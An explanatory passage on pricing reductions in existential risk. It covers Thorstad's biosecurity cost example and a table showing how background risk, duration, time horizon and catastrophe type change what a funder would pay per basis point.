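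Thorstad uses a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by 1% to show how much the value of a cut can depend on how long it lasts. At the highest estimate of that risk, 2% per century, the cut is 2 basis points. The researchers who proposed the example assumed that preventing a catastrophe would secure a million years for a population of ten billion, which implies a cost of about 13 cents per year of life saved. If total existential risk is instead 20% per century, Thorstad calculates a cost of about $50 per year of life if the cut lasts forever and $250 if it lasts one century. He estimates that the best global health charities cost about $100 per year of life, so at this level of risk, whether the programme is better value than those charities depends on how long the cut lasts.

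### What to specify before quoting a price

A funder that quotes a price should state the period it covers, the type of catastrophe, the risk from other causes, and how it will treat reductions that end early or continue after the period. Suppose it offers $100 million per basis point of total extinction risk over the next hundred years and puts the risk from other causes at 15%. A project that cuts an independent pandemic risk by 2 basis points then reduces total risk by 1.7 basis points, so the funder should pay up to $170 million for it. The table changes one or two details at a time and keeps the price per basis point the same.

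| Change | Basis points counted | Most the funder should pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | $170 million |
| Other risks total 50% | 1.0 | $100 million |
| Protection lasts 50 years, with the pandemic risk spread evenly over the century | About 0.85 | About $85 million |
| The funder counts 200 years, and both the protection and the dangers continue | 2.9 | $290 million |
| The project prevents a dictatorship 60% as bad as extinction | 1.7, each worth 60% as much | $102 million |
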